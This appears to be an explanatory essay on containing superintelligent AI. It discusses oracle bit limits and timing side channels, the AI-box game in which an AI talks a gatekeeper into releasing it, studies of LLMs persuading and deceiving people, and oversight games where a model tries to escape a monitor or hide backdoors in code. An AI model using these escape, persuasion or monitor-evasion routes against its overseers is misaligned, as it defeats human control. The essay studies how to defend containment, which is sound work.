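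The critics also object that hardening the outside world takes years. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to confine a hostile AI and also to protect infrastructure from one, which would mean securing power stations, water supplies, weapons and much else. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, most of this work would come too late. Governments would also have to take the danger seriously enough to start. RAND's researchers share at least the concern about timing. They commonly find, according to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

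Some of these objections are weaker against Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach, which aims to delay and expose an attacker rather than stop it for certain. A barrier may achieve that even if the agent eventually defeats it. But a gatekeeper who lets the agent out after a short conversation barely delays it, so persuasion remains a problem.

How much a barrier delays a more intelligent agent depends on what the agent has to wait for. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses are worth testing, its chance of picking a useful one is

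β + (1 − β)*r*.

When useful hypotheses are very rare, an agent with β = 0.9 finds them almost nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. It can never be more than nine times as fast, because each test takes both agents the same time.

Slow tests held back even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis. It needed 902 units of time in a simulated physical domain, where each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 in a digital one, where each test took one unit. Required authorizations reduced the advantage of being clever. In the digital domain, ten of them cut the β = 0.9 agent's lead over the β = 0.1 agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. For example, if one agent needs an hour for a task and a second agent needs 100 hours, but both must also wait 100 hours for approval, the first is only about twice as fast.

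These results largely follow from Luuk's assumption that intelligence helps an agent choose tests but cannot make them quicker or unnecessary. As MIRI argues, a fast thinker might replace many tests with simulations. Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker in purely digital domains and recommends designs that "put physics in the loop". That is good advice for preventing an AI from developing a new weapon in a laboratory, but breaking out of a computer is mostly a digital task. Requiring a person's approval would still slow the agent down if it could not get around the requirement.

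### The price of a tight box

The most secure box would let nothing out, but nobody could learn anything from the agent inside. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that a leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, for roughly this reason. People can observe the system only if information leaves it, and that information can affect what they do.

In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Scott Alexander illustrates the same problem with a superintelligence in an airtight cave, which he describes as "possibly safe but definitely useless". He adds that other teams would meanwhile build their own superintelligences. As a comparison, he notes that chess programs as good as Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were common about ten years later.

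An oracle is an AI confined to answering questions, which provides some of the benefit of a capable AI while keeping most of the confinement. People may also find it easier to agree on what makes an oracle safe than on how a free-acting AI should behave. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give a free-acting AI different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. An oracle's main weakness is that it might still manipulate its guards through what it says, for example by offering them a world without disease or exploiting rivalries between them. One remedy is to let it answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

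The number of bits that leave the box roughly measures how much this helps. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so ten answers can distinguish at most 2^10 = 1,024 messages.

| What the oracle may send | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers of "yes" or "no" | 1,024 | 10 |
| Ten answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 59,049 | About 16 |
| Ten three-digit numbers | 10^30 | About 100 |
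| A 1,000-word reply | About 10^1,800 | About 6,000 |

The last row assumes six characters per word, including the space, and about one bit per character, a common estimate for English. With ten yes-or-no questions, the guards could review all 1,024 possible sets of answers in advance and ask the questions only if they were willing to accept any of them, but there are far too many possible 1,000-word replies for anyone to review.

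People disagree about how many bits a confined AI can safely be allowed to send. In a discussion under *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a reader wondered whether 65,536 bits might be too few for an AI to persuade anyone to release it. The post's author replied that this allows 8,192 characters of text, which seemed more than enough, and expected even 256 bits to be too many. That is only 32 characters, which leaves little room for an argument but could still hold a password, a web address or a short threat.

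The guards also have to count the bits they did not mean to allow. If the oracle can choose which second of a minute to answer in, each yes-or-no answer carries almost seven bits, and ten answers carry about 69. The guards can close this channel by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

Limiting an oracle to a few bits makes it harder for the oracle to persuade people or smuggle out a program, but it does not limit how much harm an answer can do. In 1775, one or two lanterns in a Boston church tower were enough to signal whether British troops were leaving the city by land or by water, because people outside had already agreed what each signal would mean. An oracle might do harm without an accomplice. If a government asks it whether a drug is safe and acts on the one-bit reply, a false "yes" could kill many people.

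### Answers nobody has to trust

False answers are much less dangerous if people can check them before acting on them. Finding the prime factors of a 617-digit number may be beyond any human, but an ordinary computer can instantly multiply two proposed factors and compare the result. The check works no matter who found the factors or why. Similarly, a good railway timetable may be difficult to find, but a simple program can confirm that no two trains use the same track at the same time.

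Mathematical proofs are probably the most valuable example. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, and AI can already produce such proofs in bulk. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalized in Lean. Guards who worried about hidden messages could keep the checker inside the box, have it report only "valid" or "not valid", and delete the proof unread. With only one bit leaving the box, they could learn that a difficult theorem was true, but not why, which is often what mathematicians most want to know.

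This requires the guards to write the theorem statement themselves, or at least understand it. Otherwise the oracle could prove something that merely looks like what they asked for. They also need a checker with no flaws the oracle could exploit. Using two checkers written by different people reduces this risk, and a small program that does one job is much easier to inspect than a superintelligence.

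These tasks are easy to check because someone can specify in advance exactly what counts as a correct answer, which nobody can do for a plan to reduce poverty.

When answers can't be checked quickly, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests testing a random sample. The guards would ask the oracle only questions they could eventually answer themselves. After it had answered, they would pick perhaps a thousand answers at random and verify them thoroughly. If all of them were correct, the guards could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the oracle's answers were false. This works well against an oracle that lies often. But if the oracle lies in only one of a million answers, a sample of a thousand has a 99.9% chance of missing the lie. The guards should therefore check every answer that could do great harm, even if this uses up much of the time the oracle saved them.

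The guards could also put the same question to several slightly different oracles that cannot communicate. To deceive the guards, the oracles would all have to choose the same lie, which is unlikely if there are thousands of possible lies. But a yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree. Restricting answers to a single bit therefore weakens this check, although it also makes it harder for an oracle to persuade the guards.

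Another approach is to divide a large task into pieces that people can check separately. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* proposes that people choose between plans with advice from competing AIs, while specialized AIs carry out the steps and others monitor the work. No single AI controls the whole task, and the guards can compare each step with its budget and specification. They still have to judge the plan as a whole, because steps that all pass inspection can add up to something harmful. For example, a drug can meet every specification for purity and dose and still be wrong to give to millions of people.

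## Whether a guard can be talked into opening the door

Someone has to read what a contained agent writes. If that reader can also release the agent, it may be able to escape by persuasion alone, however strong the physical barriers and encryption are. Nobody has observed a superintelligence try this, so the evidence comes from a role-playing game that began in 2002 and from experiments on how well current AI systems persuade people.

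### The box game

Yudkowsky invented the game to answer people who said they could talk to a boxed superhuman AI by text and refuse whatever it asked. He thought a "transhuman" mind, one beyond the human level, could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He offered to play the AI in a private chat while the doubter played the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper did not release him by the end, he would pay $10.

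He played Nathan Russell on these terms in March 2002 and David McFadzean, for $20, that July. The only rules they had agreed on were secrecy and the minimum time. Afterward he wrote a fuller set for future players:

- The AI player may promise anything within the story, but may not bribe or threaten the gatekeeper in real life.
- Only a deliberate release counts. The AI player does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words, or by getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
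- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- The gatekeeper decides alone and cannot consult friends. If they ask for a week to think, the AI player can simply declare that the week has passed.
- The AI player also makes up the results of any test that the gatekeeper runs within the story.
- Neither player may reveal anything except who won, unless both agree.

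Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because anyone who read a transcript could tell themselves that they would have resisted that particular argument. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out why a gatekeeper gave in.

According to *AI-Box Experiment*, a web page about the game, Yudkowsky played five times, winning the first three and losing the last two. He says the last three games were for thousands of dollars, and that he won one of them.

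Other people took up the game, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, after an earlier loss. The game as gatekeeper took 80 minutes and ran to about 7,000 words by Tuxedage's count. According to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, so many people then asked to play that Tuxedage chose the two who offered the most money, and lost to both. One of them paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 if Tuxedage had won.

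*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* reports a win by a different AI player, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game between two people who lived together, in which the gatekeeper released the AI. Another AI player prepared a new strategy but lost. In total, the gatekeeper released the AI in six of thirteen games.

### What a release shows

Six out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often gatekeepers give in, because people are probably more likely to write about surprising games and because the players chose each other. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to box a superhuman AI and said they could not imagine it persuading them, while Tuxedage played the highest bidders. Even if Yudkowsky's five games had been a random sample, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%.

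The stakes were also unrealistically low. A gatekeeper who gave in lost some money at most, whereas a real one might believe that giving in would kill people. Yudkowsky won both of his games for small sums and only one of the three for large sums, but five games are too few to show that the money made the difference, and people willing to bet a lot may be more stubborn to begin with.

Some of the rules favored the gatekeeper, though. A real gatekeeper would have to hold out for months or years against something more persuasive than a human volunteer, and a real AI could escape by trickery. The game was therefore easier for the AI than reality in some ways and harder in others, and nobody knows which differences matter more.

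A single release is still enough to refute the claim Yudkowsky was arguing against. Someone who had firmly decided to say no, and could have won by typing "no" for two hours, let the AI out because of text that a human wrote. If a human can sometimes manage this, it would be odd to assume that a superhuman AI never could. But a release in a game does not show that the same gatekeeper would have given in with lives at stake, or even that they changed their mind about containment. One person who released the AI went on arguing for boxing. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

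He also printed a suggestion from a reader, Hal Finney, that would have strengthened the evidence. Before the game, outsiders would question the gatekeeper in public and supply them with reasons to refuse. If the gatekeeper then gave in, everyone would already have seen how committed they were to refusing.

The gatekeepers' wins show that none of the players, even those who had practiced and had money at stake, had found an argument that worked on everybody. These wins are weak evidence that a gatekeeper could resist a much better persuader, just as beating the local chess club is weak evidence that someone could beat a grandmaster.

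### AI systems as persuaders

Experiments with real AI systems avoid several of these problems, since researchers can assign people at random and compare them with a control group. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues reported four experiments that resemble one part of a gatekeeper's job, deciding whether to believe an adviser that may be lying. Participants answered 30 puzzles about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

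Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon became wary. By the last puzzle, an AI with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong still persuaded participants 48% of the time, and they trusted it no less than the AI that had always been right. In another of the experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

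The puzzles were hard and nobody had a strong reason to resist persuasion, so these percentages would not apply to a guard, but the effect of feedback probably would. A guard who asks an AI whether it is safe to release gets no feedback until after releasing it. This is another reason to ask a contained AI questions whose answers people can check.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a similar design. Of the 1,242 people they recruited online, 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Most of the quiz takers chatted with a partner who tried to steer them toward the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human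 persuaders. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 46% and 35%. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right, while those paired with Claude got 55% right when it was misleading them.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question. Among quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance fell from 73% to 60%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than the human persuaders overall, but it was better at deceiving quiz takers.

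Results from this period varied widely. Francesco Salvi, who worked on the quiz experiment, had also led a 2025 study which found that GPT-4 was more likely than a human opponent to increase agreement with its side in conversation. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the available studies and found no significant overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Differences in the model, the subject and the form of the conversation explained most of the variation between studies, although there were few studies to compare.

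Newer models have done much better, even against expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows the average shift relative to people who had chatted about something unrelated.

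| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited at random online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The average shift they produced rose to 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

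The AI finally lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the length and speed of the coached debaters, and it then did exactly as well as they did. It normally sent about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell them apart, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied.

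The people designing a box can control how much the agent writes and how fast. Strict limits on both would probably make an agent like these models only as persuasive as a very good human persuader. But people have won the box game at that level, and a superintelligence might have advantages that do not depend on volume.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Fading helps less with a door than with an election, because a gatekeeper only has to be convinced long enough to open it. It does support making gatekeepers wait before they act, but the wait might have to be long, since more than a third of the effect remained after a month in an earlier experiment.

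### From opinions to actions

A gatekeeper can sympathize with an agent without releasing it, so several experiments have measured whether people do what an AI asks. The results suggest that changing people's opinions is quite different from getting them to act.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14,779 British adults who talked with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI tried to get most of them to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI's attempts raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Across the 15 versions of the AI in the first study, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between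 how much a version changed opinions and how many signatures it got.

The explanation may be that the AI changed some people's opinions and led others to sign. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. If guards respond the same way, the greatest danger is a gatekeeper who already half believes the agent should go free. Tests of how easily an argument changes a candidate's opinions might miss that person.

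AI can also persuade people to give money. In the last of the experiments with debaters and fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers, whose firm had spent years raising money for that charity, increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. When participants received a new bonus some months later, neither effect was detectable.

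An AI's effect on what people do varies more with the setting than these figures suggest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and compared it with information cards that argued for the same side. In the investment tasks, people who talked with the AI were more likely than those who read the cards to stake bonus money on their decision. In the public policy tasks, they were more likely to agree to sign a petition but not significantly more likely to donate. In the health supplement tasks, the AI changed some beliefs but had no significant effect on what people did. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in most comparisons. A success rate from one country and one kind of request is therefore a poor guide to other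 countries or requests.

The closest experiment to a long relationship between guard and prisoner is probably *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams. Every day for a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% of them (about ten people) to do it, and the human got 18% (about four). The sample is tiny, and the two partners recommended different apps. Still, the volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, so its advantage did not fade over a week of contact as it had over the ten quiz questions.

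### A guard who expects it

None of these people had training, few had any reason to be suspicious, and all were free to sign a petition or install an app. A guard would know that the agent might try to persuade them, would have promised to refuse, and could lose their job or much more by giving in. A 13-point shift on a survey therefore doesn't imply a 13% chance that a guard would release the agent.

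An average shift in opinion doesn't show how many people would open the door. Suppose 100 gatekeepers rate their willingness to release an agent at 5 out of 100, and each would open the door only at 90 or above. If an argument moves all of them by 13 points, they end at 18 and no door opens. If it moves 14 of them to 100 and none of the others, the average shift is about the same, but 14 doors open. Containment depends much more on the few people who move furthest than on the average, which is what opinion studies are usually designed to measure.

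Preparation seems to help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a warning gave some protection to participants who read it before talking with an AI that tried to change their views. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a longer exercise, playing the part of a language model in training, gave in significantly less often across three scenarios. Everyday life may offer some protection too. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), the persuasion may have had little effect because people going about their business are less attentive than people whom researchers pay to chat, but a guard on duty has to be attentive.

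Researchers could run a more direct test with current AI. They could train people for a week, give them a code they must never type, and dock them a month's pay if they type it. The participants would then work for several weeks alongside an AI trying to get the code. If many gave in, it would be hard to trust human gatekeepers with anything more capable. If almost none did, that would be good news about current systems, but weak evidence about a superintelligence.

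Even that experiment would leave out the difficulty that a real gatekeeper has to be open to some arguments. A rule never to open the door is fairly easy to follow, but a wall could do that job without a human. People appoint a gatekeeper when they want the door to open under the right circumstances, such as when the agent has proved safe or an emergency makes its help worth the risk. The agent then only needs to make an argument that looks like one the gatekeeper should accept. The guards can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a release and collecting it themselves, so that nothing the agent says in conversation counts toward the decision.

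### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

If there is a limit to how persuasive any message can be, a superintelligence might be only slightly more persuasive than today's AI. The best data come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. The computing power used to train the models varied by a factor of more than 10,000.

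Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were modest. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points to the average shift. If that trend continued, a millionfold increase, which is six tenfold steps, would add less than 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI using the best combination of everything they had tried would shift people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5. The newer models that beat the debaters in 2026 still averaged less than 15.9 points, although the issues and participants were different.

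There are good reasons not to treat this as a ceiling. A trend that rises steadily with each tenfold increase in computing power has no upper limit built in, and scale was not the main factor. OpenAI trained two versions of GPT-4o differently in the later stages, and they were 3.5 points apart despite probably being the same size. That gap is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The experiments also measured only one short conversation about politics, so they cannot show what months of conversation would do, or what a mind might achieve with methods that no current model has.

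In the 2026 experiments, the AI moved people by an average of nearly 14 points. The highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, and coaching world-class debaters hardly helped. Someone who had seen only the human results might also have concluded that nobody could move a stranger more than about 10 points in a quarter of an hour.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories that there are "hard psychological limits" to how far people can be persuaded. One version is that people differ too much for any message to work on everyone. The data support this up to a point. In the quiz experiment, individuals chose Claude's answer anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time. With only ten questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points, but the actual figure was 20, so some people really were harder to sway. Of the participants who opposed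 a policy before discussing it with an AI in 2026, 48% ended up supporting it, so about half did not.

An agent in conversation can tailor its message to each person, but tailoring has made little difference so far. In the 2025 experiments, giving models personal information about the people they were talking to added only about 0.4 points. People may be more alike than the argument assumes, or those models may not have been very good at using the information. The second possibility is more worrying, because a more capable agent might be much better at it.

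Some people are harder to persuade than others, but this helps protect a box only if several gatekeepers must agree to open it, because the agent then has to persuade the stubborn ones too. If each gatekeeper can open it alone, the agent needs to persuade only the one who is easiest to sway.

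## Games in which the weaker side starts with an advantage

A guard starts with advantages over a prisoner, such as the walls, the keys and the power to end the contest. In a real prison, it is hard to measure how large a capability gap these advantages can make up for, but people have measured something similar in games. Chess ratings predict players' results, and a strong player can give a weaker one a head start of known size by removing one of their own pieces before the game begins.

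### The Elo scale

The usual measure of chess skill is the Elo rating, which rises when a player does better than the system predicted and falls when they do worse. A good club player might have a rating of 1800, and a grandmaster about 2500 or more. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Against an opponent rated *d* points higher, a player can expect this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

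With a rating gap of 400, 10^(400/400) is 10, so the weaker player can expect 1/11 of the points, or about 9%. With a gap of 800, 10^(800/400) is 100, and the share is 1/101, or about 1%. A draw counts as half a point, so a player who scores 9% over a hundred games may have won nine of them, or drawn eighteen and won none.

The gap between the best human and the best machine is about this large. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3700, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. The formula would give that human 0.9% of the points. (The comparison is rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.)

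A head start worth *h* rating points reduces the effective rating gap from *d* to *d* − *h*. The table shows this effect when *d* is 800.

| Value of the head start | Weaker side's expected share |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 400 points | 9% |
| 800 points | 50% |
| 1,200 points | 91% |
| 1,600 points | 99% |
| 2,400 points | 99.99% |

A head start equal to the gap only makes the contest even. Each further 400 points reduces the stronger side's share roughly tenfold, so guards who can accept one failure in ten thousand need a head start about 1,600 points larger than the gap. The formula may not be accurate for differences that large, since few people play the tens of thousands of lopsided games needed to check it.

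Heavy favorites do sometimes lose. *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (Ris, 2026) presents a game in which a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko without a head start. Against an opponent rated 2700, a player rated 1858 can expect 0.8% of the points. *Greatest Olympiad Underdogs* (Ris, 2026) shows another upset across a gap of almost 600 points, in which a player lost a winning advantage through one oversight. Ris chose these games because they were upsets, so they don't show how often upsets happen. A guard with a large enough head start is the favorite, so an agent's escape would be an upset too.

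### What a missing piece is worth

Chess players call a head start "odds". At knight odds, for example, the stronger side begins without one of its knights. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* cites an estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Kaufman has also estimated the other pieces' values at the start of a game, most recently in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, taking the pawn in front of the king's bishop as one unit. Multiplying the two estimates gives a rough value for each piece in rating points.

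| Missing piece | Value in pawns | Approximate value in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 200 |
| Knight | 3 | 600 |
| Bishop | 3.5 | 700 |
| Rook | 4 | 800 |
| Queen | 8 | 1,600 |

The values chess beginners learn, five pawns for a rook and nine for a queen, apply to the endgame, when few pieces remain.

The essay used the same kind of arithmetic to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, had an Elo strength of about 3500. The essay estimated that without its queen, AlphaZero would play like someone rated 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it. By the Elo formula, the program would score only about 0.3% of the points on average. This prediction was reasonable, but engines built since then specifically to play at odds do far better.

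### Engines built to play from behind

An ordinary engine plays badly with a large handicap because it chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. If every line loses against perfect play, it has little basis for choosing the lines in which a human would go wrong. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an earlier odds experiment in which the engine did badly, and a reader suggested this as the reason.

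The volunteers behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero trained versions of it to start a piece down. Contributors explain in Kaufman's discussion of the million games that a network with a missing piece played between 100,000 and 500,000 games against networks that imitate humans, and learned how to play with the handicap and what mistakes people tend to make. In February 2025 the developers added a search method that looks ahead on the assumption that the opponent will keep making human mistakes. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes this method.

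The engines' results improved quickly. According to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, Leela Chess Zero originally added its queen-odds bot as a challenge for lower-rated players. By the end of 2025, a human needed to be almost as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even with it in blitz (games in which each player has only a few minutes). At knight odds, the older engine Komodo Dragon had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in three matches against grandmasters. *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela Chess Zero's new network won fourteen games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

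The table gives results from 2025 and 2026. A time of "3 + 2" means the human had three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

| Handicap | Human opponents | Time | Games | Engine's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 16 | 88% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Long games | 8 | 44% |
| Rook | Players in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 + 2 | 59 | 75% |
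| Rook | 17 players rated from 1900 to 2463 | 90 + 30 | 31 | 71% |
| Queen for a knight | Felix Xie, International Master | 3 + 1 | 57 | 56% |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 + 1 | 34 | 41% |

Nakamura is one of the world's best blitz players. He won his first game against Leela at knight odds and later lost ten in a row, but he still did better than his rivals. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) notes that other members of the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games without a win. Nakamura later played a match at rook odds and lost that too, by 9.5 to 4.5. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), he had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

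The newest figures come from a challenge in March 2026, in which the engine gave up its queen and the human only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player who came out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus a second per move, and only Xiong won the prize. Two other grandmasters and nine International Masters failed at that speed. Kaufman wrote that month in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026) that players below the title of FIDE Master (usually a rating of 2300) generally can't win a blitz match even when the engine starts without its queen and they keep all their pieces.

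Whittington objected that fast games prove little, because people make careless mistakes when they have no time to think. Longer games support this objection. In the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Blass (2025) quotes the result of eight slow games that Benjamin, a grandmaster, played at knight odds against the bot Leela in January 2025. Benjamin won two, drew five and lost one. In the same thread, Kaufman reports that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, scored half a point from nine blitz games against the same bot.

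Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) quantifies the value of extra time. The human players had 90 minutes each and competed for prize money, while the engine moved at blitz speed in up to twelve games at once. The engine's performance rating at rook odds was about 2321 in these games, compared with 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters. Slow play was therefore worth about 600 rating points to the humans, as much as an extra knight. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a human would need a rating of about 2400 to play the engine evenly at rook odds, and 2600 at knight odds. Guards who can pause an agent and take a week over each answer have a similar advantage if they use the time.

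The humans in Jerusalem also had to play very accurately. When Kaufman checked their moves with Stockfish, every winner had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some players lost with 90% or more. In theory a large enough material advantage wins by force, so the engine, however strong, can come back only if the human makes mistakes. The head start the weaker side needs therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes, as well as on how good the stronger side is.

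Guards have one advantage that the chess players did not, because a draw, in which the prisoner stays where it is, would count as a success. Benjamin lost only one of his eight games, and participants in the 2026 challenge found draws fairly easy to get, since the engine would often repeat moves when it was far behind. But the players in Jerusalem lost 18 of their 31 games with an extra rook, and even one escape in every eight attempts would be far too many for a prison.

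### Safeguards as extra pieces

Aharon Azulay used odds chess to argue that safeguards might work against a superintelligence. He was replying online to a researcher who doubted that any method could be reliable, because it is so hard to foresee how a much smarter system would get around it. Azulay wrote that he could beat Stockfish if it started without its queen, and that monitoring an AI's behavior and studying its internal workings might similarly be "the extra pieces we can use to reliably win".

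Azulay called the analogy imperfect from the start, and the odds engines exposed one weakness in it. He had guessed that humans would still reliably beat an engine trained for queen odds even if somebody spent trillions of dollars on it. When another reader asked whether he could beat Leela's queen-odds bot, he admitted that he might not be able to, but said that top players could and that he would bet on himself against a god who started without a queen and a knight. His guess about queen odds is probably right for strong players in slow games, but it is already wrong for most people in blitz.

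Azulay's more serious doubt was whether people would keep their advantage. The guards have it inside a laboratory, but an AI that got out and ran itself on millions of hacked personal computers would have removed much of its own handicap. A chess engine can't put its queen back on the board, whereas an agent that gets past one safeguard may gain resources that help it against the next. Azulay thought people had a chance as long as they kept the game unbalanced in their favor.

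Another participant agreed that a human could beat a god in a sufficiently unbalanced game, but thought this was not very useful because it is hard to judge how unbalanced the game needs to be. Odds chess supports this criticism. The rules of chess are completely known and people have played at odds for centuries, yet a sensible estimate of a queen's value turned out to be far too high for fast games once somebody trained an engine to play without one. Guards who test a box against an agent that has never practiced escaping could overestimate their advantage in the same way.

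### Weaker models guarding stronger ones

Researchers have also applied Elo ratings to games that look more like guarding. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play each other in pairs, with one as the "Guard" and the other as "Houdini", which tries to defeat the Guard's oversight. They used four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy among them.
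- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model puts a hidden flaw in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role. They compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. They expected ratings in a game to stay flat until models were capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once there was nothing more to learn. The ratings in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy fitted this pattern.

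The slope of that line determines how much an advantage in general ability matters in a particular game. If each point of general ability adds half a point of skill at the game, and the two roles are otherwise evenly matched, a 400-point gap in general ability becomes a 200-point gap in the game, and the weaker side can expect to win 24% of the time instead of 9%. If the slope is zero, greater general ability does not help in that game.

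The slopes varied a great deal between games. In Debate, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Wargames showed a similar pattern. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, but mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a flawed program that worked as intended. Once they had written one, they were no better than weaker models at getting it past inspection.

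Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well a trusted model could oversee one rated 400 points higher in general ability. They let the Guard work through a chain, in which it oversees a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
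| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

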